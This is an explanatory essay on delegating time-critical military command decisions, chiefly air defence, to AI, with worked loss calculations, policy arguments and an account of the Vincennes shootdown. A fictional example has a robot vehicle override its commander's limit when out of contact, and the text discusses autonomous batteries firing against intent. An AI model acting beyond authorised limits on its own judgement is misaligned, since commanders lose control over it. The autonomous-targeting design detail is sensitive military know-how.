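# Efficiency and effectiveness when time-critical command decisions are delegated to AI

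## Efficiency, effectiveness and the cost of delay

Command and control (C2) is the military term for the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces. It includes the radar operator who reports an aircraft, the staff who work out whose aircraft it is, the officer who may order an attack on it, and the radios and software that connect them. Armed forces have used computers in this work since the 1950s, mostly to collect and display information. Newer systems, many of them using artificial intelligence (AI), also identify what the sensors have detected and recommend a response, and a few can fire without human approval. Their main attraction is speed. A commander under missile attack may have two minutes or only twenty seconds to decide, and software can produce an answer in a fraction of that time. But the answer may be wrong, so a commander who delegates the decision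 to a machine has to judge beforehand how often that will happen.

Efficiency here means how quickly, and with how little human effort, an organisation produces a decision. Effectiveness means how good the decision's outcome is, measured against what the commander is trying to achieve and must avoid. Schmidt (2022), in *Possibilities and Limits of a C2 (R)Evolution*, compares a C2 system to the conductor of an orchestra. A better conductor can help the players both to play faster and to come closer to a perfect performance, but an orchestra can also rush a symphony and spoil it, so efficiency and effectiveness do not always go together. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* extends the comparison to delegation. A conductor may give the musicians more freedom within the broad guidance when conditions allow, but the difficulty with AI is knowing when they do.

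### One decision, from detection to firing

In an invented example, a battery of interceptor missiles protects an airbase. Its radar detects an object 40 kilometres away, flying low towards the base at 250 metres a second. At that speed, it could be a cruise missile or a friendly fighter returning with a broken radio. The object will reach the base in 160 seconds, but the crew wants to destroy it at least 5 kilometres out, a point it will pass after 140 seconds. The interceptor needs about 20 seconds to launch and fly that far, so the order to fire must come within 120 seconds of detection. Those 120 seconds are the time budget, the time between the first warning and the last moment when a decision can still affect the outcome.

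The crew spends the first 10 seconds collecting enough radar returns to determine the object's course and speed. Over the next 30 seconds, an operator sends a coded electronic query, which a friendly military aircraft should answer automatically, and compares the track with the flight plans on file. The operator gets no answer and finds no matching plan. A second operator calls the aircraft on the emergency radio frequency and waits 30 seconds for a reply. A staff officer then takes 20 seconds to lay out the courses of action, which are plans that set out which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Here the choices are to fire one interceptor, to fire two, or to hold fire and send everyone on the base to shelter. The commander thinks for 20 seconds and gives the order. The whole sequence takes 110 seconds, which leaves a margin of ten seconds.

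Only the commander in this sequence has decision authority, the power to make a choice take effect. Everyone else contributes information or advice. A 2017 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States urged explicit thought about which decision rights armed forces will delegate to "non-human entities".

Software can enter the sequence at several points. C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, describes AI contributing to the command cycle from better sensing to better understanding of the situation, which in the example covers most of the work before the commander's turn. A decision-support system is software that gathers information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. If the battery's software proposes an interception and waits for the commander to press a button, the commander is a human in the loop, who must approve each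 action. If it fires by itself unless the commander intervenes, the commander is a human on the loop, who watches and can stop the machine. Both arrangements may use the same screen and the same officer, but if the commander hesitates too long, the battery fires only when the commander is on the loop.

Further along the scale, people make their decisions earlier. *Losing the Loop*, a model from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), includes a level of "conditional autonomy" at which a system selects and carries out actions within a defined set of missions. People exercise their authority when they design and authorise the system, perhaps months before it acts, and they decide about a class of objects rather than a specific one.

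Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that decision-support systems preserve human authority over the use of force on paper, while time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software reduce the person to a marginal role. A commander who receives a recommendation with five seconds left can accept it or let the time run out, but cannot properly examine it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Denmark's Centre for Military Studies (2025) lists this bias among the risks of decision-support AI, and lists less human labour, faster combination of intelligence sources and a fuller picture of the situation among the gains. Officers need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability at the task warrants.

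The time available limits how much human judgement a force can use. Suppose software in the battery does the tracking, identification checks and planning in 5 seconds instead of the 60 the crew needed. The radio call still takes 30 seconds, because a pilot needs time to reply, but the commander now has 85 seconds left instead of 30. The crew can use the extra 55 seconds to make a second call. Greater efficiency at one step has allowed greater effectiveness at another, without anyone giving up authority.

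If the object flies at 750 metres a second, it passes the 5-kilometre point after about 47 seconds, and the time budget falls to 27 seconds, too short for even one radio call. More objects also leave less time for each. A crew that handles four slow objects one after another has 30 seconds for each instead of 120. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), a report from a US policy organisation, anticipates wars with large numbers of robotic and autonomous systems on both sides. In such cases, the commander's decision comes too late unless software takes over some of the judgement as well as the preparation.

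### Automation, autonomy and a possible trade-off

In *AI in Future C2*, a paper for a research symposium on command and control, Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Bjurström (2023) place AI systems along two dimensions, automation and autonomy. They define automation as the use of AI to standardise and speed up the steps of a decision. It serves efficiency and, they say, need not reduce accuracy or precision. Autonomy is the AI's influence, relative to the human decision maker's, on determining the utility, or worth, of the outcome, and so on which outcome the force pursues or accepts. Autonomy affects effectiveness. They ask whether the two goals trade off when time is short, and so whether a commander can trust an AI system to make decisions that are both efficient and effective.

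Automation and autonomy are easy to confuse because people use both words to mean that a machine does the task. Software that calculates an interception point in a millisecond is highly automated but has almost no autonomy, because the commander has already chosen what to intercept. An overnight planning system has considerable autonomy if it decides which of two towns gets the only available battery, even though the decision isn't urgent.

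The answer may also differ between systems. In the air-defence case, saving the first 55 seconds took nothing away from the commander. Saving the last 20 means removing the commander's own deliberation, so the outcome then reflects the preferences the designers built into the software. If that pattern is typical, there is no trade-off over much of the range, but a steep one when the time budget is smallest.

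In a later presentation, *Loyal Servant or Loose Cannon?*, Bakken, Lund-Kordahl and Eide predict what people will do there. They cross time pressure with what they call wickedness, meaning volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity. They also distinguish classic AI, which follows explicit rules for specific tasks, from generative AI, which learns patterns from data and produces new content.

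| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low time pressure | Classic AI, supervised | Generative AI, supervised |
| High time pressure | Classic AI, autonomous | Generative AI, autonomous |

Four hypotheses follow from the grid: decision makers will tend to use more supervised AI under low time pressure, more autonomous AI under high time pressure, more classic AI in simple settings, and more generative AI in complex ones. The proposed experiment would vary the scenario, its complexity and the time pressure, observe how people use AI for decision support, and then examine performance and learning. The presentation includes no results.

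The grid is conjecture, but it deserves attention because it concerns how people behave. If time pressure does push them towards autonomous AI, it will do so whether or not the AI is good enough. This is especially a problem in the lower right-hand corner, where a commander would be most inclined to let an autonomous generative system act. Bakken and his co-authors warn that nobody can fully test such systems against unforeseen threats, so prior testing offers the least assurance there.

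The definitions shift a little between the two works. In the presentation, automation takes over cognitive effort, and the system can do only what its designers built it to do. Autonomy transfers cognitive control, and is the degree to which a system can achieve mission goals under significant uncertainty and without outside help. This definition describes a capability, whereas the 2023 definition concerns influence. A system may be able to achieve a goal unaided but have no authority to try, and a force under pressure may give authority to a system that lacks the ability. The 2023 sense is more useful for questions of delegation because it separates what a machine can do from what a commander lets it decide. Bakken has since moved towards measuring the capability, with a paper listed in the International Command and Control Institute's *30th ICCRTS* programme on a performance benchmark,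 based on manoeuvre warfare theory, for autonomous, self-improving AI agents.

### Lateness as a kind of error

In air defence, a decision has to be timely to be good, because a correct identification that arrives after 130 seconds protects the base no better than a wrong one. Speed and quality are opposites when delay does no harm, because each second saved then loses some accuracy.

In a standard decision-theoretic formulation, given in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991), the value of an outcome depends on the action, the true state of the world and the time of the action. The expected utility of action A at time t is the sum, over all possible states H, of each state's probability multiplied by u(A, H, t). In the simplest case, the battery can fire or hold fire and the object is or is not a threat, which gives four outcomes. Firing at a real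 threat loses value with delay, but holding fire on a friendly aircraft is as good at 100 seconds as at 10.

While the value of acting declines with delay, further evidence reduces the decision maker's uncertainty about the object. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected gain from better information exceeds the loss from acting later. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry apply the same reasoning to how much information a person should stop to review. They point out that in many urgent situations, information about how the state is developing is irrelevant or arrives too late to act on.

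The longer a commander waits to fire, the stronger the evidence needed to justify the shot, because delay makes the shot less likely to stop a real missile but no less harmful to a friendly pilot. Suppose that a false engagement (attacking something the force should have left alone) and a missed threat (failing to stop something it should have stopped) are equally harmful. If an interceptor always worked, the commander should fire once the probability of a threat passed one half. But an early shot leaves time for a second, and the pair might succeed nine times in ten, while a single last-moment shot might succeed half the time. The commander should then fire early if the probability of a threat exceeds about 0.53, but late only if it exceeds about 0.67. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence improves fast enough to make up for the lower chance of a successful interception.

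In *Time-Critical Reasoning* (1997), Horvitz and Seiver distinguish an "urgency" pattern, in which the loss grows steadily with delay, from a "deadline" pattern, in which delay causes little or no loss up to some point and a large loss after it. The battery faces both, since each second of delay reduces the chance of a second shot, and at 120 seconds the first shot is lost too. Where the deadline pattern dominates, an answer in 2 seconds has no advantage over an answer in 60 unless somebody uses the spare time. Horvitz and Seiver propose the expected cost of delayed action as a measure, and note that the best action may change as the situation develops. For the battery, it may be a radio call at 40 seconds and a launch at 115.

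### Comparing a person with a machine

Both kinds of mistake, and lateness with them, fit into one formula. Sheridan and Parasuraman, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should have a detection task. It requires the rates of misses and false alarms for each of them, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability that there is something to detect. A simplified version for air defence counts only losses:

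Expected loss = (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false engagement) + p × m × (cost of a missed threat)

Here p is the base rate, the share of detected objects that are real threats. The false-engagement rate f is the share of harmless objects that the decision maker attacks. The missed-threat rate m is the share of real threats that get through, including those that do so because time ran out, so deciding too slowly raises m.

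The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real crew or system. The human is careful but often late, with f = 0.01 and m = 0.30. The machine responds quickly but is somewhat too ready to act, so it has f = 0.03 and m = 0.05. Each mistake of either kind counts as a loss of 1.

| Base rate p | Human: expected loss | Machine: expected loss | Human: mistakes per 1,000 objects | Machine: mistakes per 1,000 objects |
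|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.04 | 5 false engagements, 150 missed threats | 15 false engagements, 25 missed threats |
| 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 9 false engagements, 22 missed threats | 28 false engagements, 4 missed threats |
| 0.02 | 0.0158 | 0.0304 | 10 false engagements, 6 missed threats | 29 false engagements, 1 missed threat |

When half the objects are threats (p = 0.5), the machine loses about a quarter of what the human loses, but when one in fifty is a threat (p = 0.02), it loses about twice as much as the human. The two break even near p = 0.074, or roughly one threat in every fourteen objects. Only the mix of traffic changes between the rows; the ability of each decision maker stays the same. About 3 per cent of the machine's shots hit the wrong object at p = 0.5, compared with about 61 per cent at p = 0.02, where far more of the objects are harmless. Calibrated trust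 in this machine would therefore mean relying on it during a mass raid and overruling it, or switching it off, on a day of mostly civilian traffic.

Much of the machine's advantage may come from its speed. Suppose that the human runs out of time in a quarter of all cases and then does not fire. The human's overall error rates then imply a false-engagement rate of about 0.013 and a missed-threat rate of about 0.067 in the other three quarters, when there is enough time. If the human always had enough time, the break-even base rate would rise from 0.074 to 0.5, and the machine would be the better choice only when most of the objects were hostile. A force that could give its crews a longer warning, say by placing a radar further forward, might therefore gain as much as one that delegated the decision.

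The harm each kind of error causes matters as much as the error rates. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting one missile through, the break-even base rate rises from 0.074 to about 0.44. If the missile carries a nuclear warhead and letting it through is ten times as bad as shooting down an airliner, the rate falls to about 0.008. Testing cannot determine this ratio of harms, because it is a judgement about what the commander must protect and avoid. The confidence level at which an automatic system fires implies such a ratio, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. This is autonomy in the 2023 sense, and a commander may reasonably object to it even when the machine's error rates are excellent.

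### What the formula needs and seldom gets

The expected-loss formula assumes that the probabilities are known. *Challenges in understanding AI*, a presentation by Staffas, Bjurström and Roxström on what future officers need to know, distinguishes risk, where the decision maker knows every possible outcome and its probability, from uncertainty, where some outcomes or probabilities are unknown. War largely involves uncertainty, and the base rate is the hardest probability to know because the enemy decides how many missiles to launch and when. A commander can still apply the formula to a range of base rates. If intelligence suggests that between 1 and 4 per cent of tracks are hostile, the hypothetical human is the better choice across the whole range, and if it suggests between 30 and 70 per cent, the machine is better. If the range is 5 to 10 per cent, the calculation does not show which to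 choose.

The error rates also vary. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans with Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* treats time pressure, stress and the timing of decisions as three separate influences on the individual. A crew's record in a calm exercise, even one with the same time limit, may therefore overstate how well it would perform under attack. Stress does not affect a machine, but its measured error rates apply only to objects like those in its tests.

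The comparison so far has also been between a person alone and a machine alone, but most forces intend to use both together. Putting a human in the loop can raise or lower the loss. Suppose a commander reviews every launch the invented machine proposes. If the commander approves everything but is too slow one time in ten, the pair's loss at p = 0.5 is 0.086, more than double the machine's own. If the commander is always in time, stops two thirds of the false engagements and wrongly blocks one valid launch in fifty, the loss at p = 0.02 is about 0.011, lower than either could achieve alone.

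## The arguments for and against delegating when time is short

### The advantage of deciding first

The most common argument for delegation is that a force that lets software decide will gain the initiative over one that insists on human decisions. In combat, each side's actions change the situation the other side faces, so a side that observes, decides and acts sooner leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Software can get through that cycle faster than people can. Military writers usually express this argument through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision making developed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd.

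Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that the advantage is moving towards forces that can act coherently in every domain at the speed of computers. The US Department of War (2026) adopted a similar view as policy in a January memorandum, in which its secretary told senior commanders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Most of the memorandum concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast a battery fires. But one of its projects is to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

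The value of speed depends on how fast the opponent acts. Suppose a mobile missile launcher fires once when it reaches a site and drives off six minutes later. A force that needs ten minutes to find and strike the launcher will always miss it, while one that needs five will hit it. Cutting the five minutes to one brings no further benefit until the launcher crews learn to leave after two. Each side then has a reason to speed up when the other does, and neither gains a lasting lead.

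*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) objects that the popular version of the loop leaves out most of what Boyd meant. Boyd emphasised orientation, the step at which a commander uses experience, culture and new information to make sense of what the sensors report. A force that orients badly will only make its mistakes sooner if it speeds up the loop. Boyd also held that the fast rhythm of small units must fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the whole force loses its cohesion. Johnson points out that trusted junior officers can speed up the loop without any machine, because they do not have to refer each decision upwards. The tempo argument is therefore a good argument for moving decisions closer to the action, but it favours software over a lieutenant only when there is too little time for the lieutenant to decide.

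A related argument for delegating applies even when there is plenty of time. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that an enemy can jam the radio link a person uses to control a machine. A machine that has to ask permission for everything is useless once the link fails.

### People as a bottleneck

A force could accept all this and still keep a person in the loop, on the ground that a person and a machine together decide better than either alone. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, attack that assumption in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They reconstruct the reasoning behind US policy as follows:

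1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines lack.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people lack.
3. Together they have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore they will perform better together than either would alone.

Hill and Gerras doubt the conclusion even if all three premises are true, because the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions under which someone makes it. Their title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and they start hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got through and orders the belt to run faster.

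In the military version, sensors and autonomous weapons produce a stream of decisions that the officer cannot slow down. Suppose software makes a recommendation every 20 seconds and a proper review takes 30. After an hour, the officer has reviewed 120 of the 180 recommendations, and the newest will wait half an hour. The launcher stays put for six minutes, and the wait exceeds that only twelve minutes into the shift. From then on, targets will have left by the time the officer finishes a careful review, so even correct decisions come too late.

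Hill and Gerras expect officers in this position to improvise. They may bundle several recommendations into one approval. In the example, approving three at a time clears the queue but leaves ten seconds for each. They may accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it shows them less information or handles more cases by itself. The force still claims to have a human in the loop, but the machine makes the decisions, including some that its designers meant a person to make. Since the parts of such a system depend closely on one another, a shortcut at one desk can cause failures elsewhere that nobody there can explain.

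The essay's evidence is thin, consisting of the comedy, some psychology and the testimony of officers who used an Israeli targeting system. Its account of the shortcuts is still convincing, partly because Johnson, a critic of automation, predicts the same thing. In a summary of his article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he warns that junior leaders under pressure may reconfigure algorithms without authority. He blames the drive for speed, whereas Hill and Gerras blame the decision to include a person who slows the process.

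Hill and Gerras's argument supports less than full delegation, though. It shows that one person who must approve everything at a machine's pace will do it badly, but not that the machine would do well alone. That depends on the machine's error rates, which the expected-loss formula requires but the essay does not give. A force could also reduce the pace by having the software pass on fewer recommendations, or assign three officers to review them. They reply that help is hard to find when everyone is overloaded, which is true of a large war but not of every engagement. They also accept that people and AI will probably work well together in some settings.

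They also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to human life might choose more humanely than a person who uses AI only for advice. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than an analyst, had selected them. Whether officers think of targets the same way is an open question.

### Situations without precedent

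Opponents of delegation argue that war keeps producing cases unlike any in the software's training data. To deal with one, a commander has to reason by abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for something unfamiliar. Systems that learn from past data reason by induction, extending old patterns to new cases, so on this view they will fail when the situation is new. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so opponents conclude that people should keep the decision.

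Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, apply this argument to the use of large language models in military planning. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. Johnson applies it to command generally and gives two further reasons. First, there are hardly any data for some of the gravest decisions, such as those in a nuclear war, so developers would have to train the software on simulations. Second, an enemy tries to break the rules a system has learned. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a robot vehicle whose sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead, when the "truck" is a set of cardboard wheels made to fool it. The 95 per cent measures how well the image fits the model, and the enemy has designed the image to fit.

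People also do badly in unfamiliar situations. Johnson concedes that human rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots, and Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to decide badly, late or not at all. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an Army War College exercise in which a language model failed to mention Taiwan, but the example is weak because the students had not mentioned it either. The relevant evidence would be error rates for people and machines on the same unfamiliar cases, and neither Johnson nor Wilcox and Metcalf provide any.

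Claims about what AI cannot do also become outdated quickly. Wilcox and Metcalf rely on exercises from July 2025 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They call their evidence anecdotal and acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. They still argue that such models cannot reason abductively because of how they are built, but a few trials of one model cannot establish that. They also describe AI as combining existing concepts into new patterns, but that description would fit much human invention too.

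The Department of War wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, so published findings about a model's strengths or weaknesses may describe software that the forces no longer use. If a force measures a model's error rate in March and replaces the model in April, it has to measure the new model's error rate too.

The novelty argument still holds in a narrower form, because copies of the same program share the same blind spots. A decoy that fools one battery will fool every battery with that software, possibly within the same minute, whereas human crews differ and some would hesitate. A machine with a better average record than a crew's could therefore still produce rare but very large failures. This objection is strongest when people have time to think about what they are seeing. A crew with 27 seconds to decide, as with the faster missile, has little chance of correctly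 identifying something that the software has misidentified.

### What delay is worth

Saving time can also remove a useful delay. While a commander waits, more information may arrive or the adversary may back down, but an attack cannot be undone. A commander who acts at the first opportunity gives up the chance of a better outcome, and this will happen more often with faster systems. INSS's *Losing the Loop* makes a version of this argument, saying that friction (the delays and difficulties of getting anything done in war) used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI is removing it. The usual historical example is the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet officer doubted a computer's warning of incoming missiles.

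Waiting can be better than firing at once, as in a hypothetical case where patrol boats approach a disputed island. If the defender fires immediately, it loses 10 units in the resulting clash. If it waits ten minutes, there is a 70 per cent chance that the boats turn back and nothing is lost, and a 30 per cent chance that they land troops, in which case the defender loses 20 units removing them. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 6 units, and waiting is better whenever the chance of the boats turning back is above one half. A defender that always fires at once never learns how likely the boats were to turn back, and it will record a series of prevented landings even though most of the boats would have turned back anyway.

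Johnson thinks AI is badly equipped to answer questions such as when to step back from the brink. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's distinction between tightly coupled systems, in which one step sets off the next almost at once, and loosely coupled ones, which leave people time to notice an error and recover. Requiring a person to approve an action loosens the coupling, even if that person's judgment is no better than the machine's.

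Not all delay is useful, however. Devitt cites research suggesting that people put off decisions partly because they dislike ambiguity. Earlier training in handling uncertain information, without time pressure, helped people decide faster.

In missile defence, almost nothing relevant can change during a pause, because the enemy has already fired and the only information still to come is a few more radar returns. The case for delay therefore applies to the earlier decision to switch the battery to automatic and the later decision about how to retaliate, but not to automatic fire in the last 27 seconds. Annett similarly would keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and on the loop where tempo matters most. But she also notes that fast decisions leave fewer opportunities for political intervention. A string of automatic engagements, each defensible, could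 commit a government to a war before any minister had considered it.

### Deciding in advance

Three recent proposals build on the idea that people may be able to deliberate in advance, even if nobody can during the 27 seconds. Devitt calls for "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they will accept if they become unable to decide. *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), a Breaking Defense article by Annett and James Giordano, proposes a model named SYNTHComm, which builds the commander's intent into the software. Annett and Giordano argue that approval of a specific strike comes far too late, because by then the algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Hepworth and colleagues start from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how.

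People first write down the limits. In Devitt's version, the commander works with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and simulation specialists. They run the system through many scenarios and slow the fast ones down, so that the commander can examine each choice the machine would make in a fraction of a second. The resulting directive sets out the missions it covers, the terrain and weather it assumes, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Devitt compares the commander's signature to a patient's informed consent. The signature carries moral responsibility only if the commander had the relevant facts, including the system's weaknesses.

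For the air-defence battery, the commander might aim to stop missiles without attacking friendly or civilian aircraft. The directive could let the battery fire by itself only at objects that are flying towards the base at more than 600 metres a second, are outside the civil air corridor and give no coded reply. The permission could lapse after six hours or once the battery has fired eight interceptors, whichever comes first. The commander would decide all other cases.

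Engineers then have to encode these sentences. Annett and Giordano propose two main instruments, constraints and weights, and the choice between them can change whether the battery fires. If the corridor is a constraint, the battery never fires into it. If it is a weight, the software might subtract 10 points for a shot into the corridor. Suppose it also values the base at 50 points and puts the probability that an object is a missile at 0.3. The expected benefit of firing is then 15 points, which exceeds the 10-point penalty, so the battery fires into the corridor.

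SYNTHComm expresses the weighting mathematically. Annett and Giordano treat a system's behaviour as a mixture of components that change at different rates. The slow components include the mission's purpose and the legal limits, and the fast ones are reactions to local events. They write the mixture as A(f), where f is the frequency. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens some components and weakens others, as an equaliser does with bass and treble, and the result is S(f), the system's actual behaviour. So far this is more a metaphor than a method, because the article does not explain how to assign a frequency to a decision or derive W(f) from a commander's order. Its diagram also uses S(f) for something else, the supervisory constraints.

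Annett and Giordano also have not settled how much live approval should remain. *Losing the Loop* combines compulsory human checkpoints when there is a risk of escalation with greater autonomy when time is short. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* presents a version of SYNTHComm in which choosing and attacking a target require immediate human approval. Under that rule, the battery could never fire by itself.

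The system compares its sensor readings with the conditions in the directive, acts if they match, and keeps a record for the commander. An object approaching the battery at 750 metres a second meets every condition, so the battery fires. If the object is approaching at 250 metres a second, it does not meet the speed condition, and the system refers it to the crew, who have their full 120 seconds.

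### Cases that the commander did not foresee

A directive can go wrong in an unforeseen case without anyone noticing. Suppose an allied supersonic missile passes over the base on its way to a target beyond it. The missile meets every condition in the directive, so the battery shoots it down, against the commander's intent. The software does not refer the case to the crew, because nothing in its data marks the case as unusual. When an object falls outside the conditions, the failure is at least visible. For example, a new type of enemy missile that flies at 550 metres a second would go to the crew, who would have about 44 seconds to deal with it.

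Devitt acknowledges this problem and reports ample evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways the document did not cover. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will not depart from what the commander authorised. The restriction helps, but the machine destroys the allied missile because it obeys strictly. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a patient's directive, whereas nobody has time to interpret the battery's.

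Hepworth and colleagues give a more flexible answer in a fictional story about a robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks for a report and a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, adding 2 or 3 per cent, it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when contact resumes, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

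They present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and in this case it is, because stopping to wait for a signal might have killed the soldier. They also use the story and a literature review to upgrade an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, who thought machines could follow a commander's intent only in part. But the writers chose the story's ending, so it cannot show that a real machine would interpret intent so well. They acknowledge that nobody may be able to predict such a system's actions in every circumstance. Engineers would also need a way to put intent into a form a machine can use, and the writers suggest building on existing work to do this.

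The story also depends on the limit being one that the commander could accept being broken. A commander can approve a detour halfway through, but not an interception. The commander would therefore have to specify in the directive, for each limit, whether the machine may relax it when it cannot reach anyone. A commander might well allow this for a journey time and refuse it for the rules on what to attack. Refusing also carries a risk, because an enemy who learns that the battery holds fire outside its conditions can build missiles that fall outside them, for example by flying at 590 metres a second.

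## Mistaken shootdowns by the USS Vincennes and by Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's officers had identified the aircraft themselves and misread data that their computer had recorded correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. In these cases the computer misidentified the aircraft, and the crews accepted its identification.

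Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, and Patriot both followed rules written by engineers, rather than learning from data as modern AI does. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a modern image classifier or language model would be wrong. The cases are more useful as evidence about the people, who had minutes or less to decide how far to rely on a machine.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

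The *Vincennes* was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. Its crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* by mistake the year before, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The *Vincennes* was fighting the gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military aircraft.

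The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. IFF ("identification friend or foe") is the kind of coded query the invented battery sent. Any aircraft may reply in Mode III, but the crew associated one Mode II code with Iranian F-14s.

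| Time (GMT) | Distance, nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, Mode III reply | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet and climbing, Mode III only | Reported a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | Above 7,000 feet and climbing | Told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching |
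| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet and climbing | Warned the aircraft again; the captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet and climbing | Began, late in the minute, to report a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

Seven minutes is much longer than the invented battery's 120 seconds, but the captain, Will Rogers, used little of it on the airliner. He learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and the gunboats and a jammed gun took most of his attention. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. Fogarty's team also noted that naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could identify the targets.

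The crew probably mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a setting on one console. To query an aircraft's transponder, the ship's identification supervisor had to set the distance to query, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left it on the airport at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered instead. Aegis never attached a Mode II (military) reply to the airliner's track. But the supervisor announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuits, another operator put the label on the large shared screen, and the crew kept it although they received no further military reply. When one officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft was commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

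The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude, although Fogarty's team considered it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Crew members had to read it as a number on their consoles. About half a minute before the firing order, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the operator's own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have been repeating what they had heard.

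Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine the discrepancy. From their analysis, he concluded that stress and fixation on one task might have led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, the operator would have interpreted each new piece of information to fit an attack. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator had confused the falling distance with the altitude, or had called out only distances and others took them for altitudes.

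The data tapes record other signs of strain. One operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, because the officer who had to authorise it had not completed the sequence of commands. Aegis rejected that officer's wrong keystrokes, but it had no equivalent check on whether the target was an airliner.

### Would better information have saved Flight 655?

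Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the errors had mattered so much. In his endorsement of the report, he argued that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked the ship. He also argued that the crew would still have treated the aircraft as a possible enemy without the F-14 label, because it was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered any warning. Crist, however, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

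Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from an attacking aircraft. This suggests that contrary evidence could still influence him, so an accurate report of a steady climb might have influenced him too. If Crowe was right, however, better displays would not have been enough. The crew would still have been ready to shoot down any airliner that took off at the wrong moment and did not reply, and the remedy would have been a stricter standard for firing.

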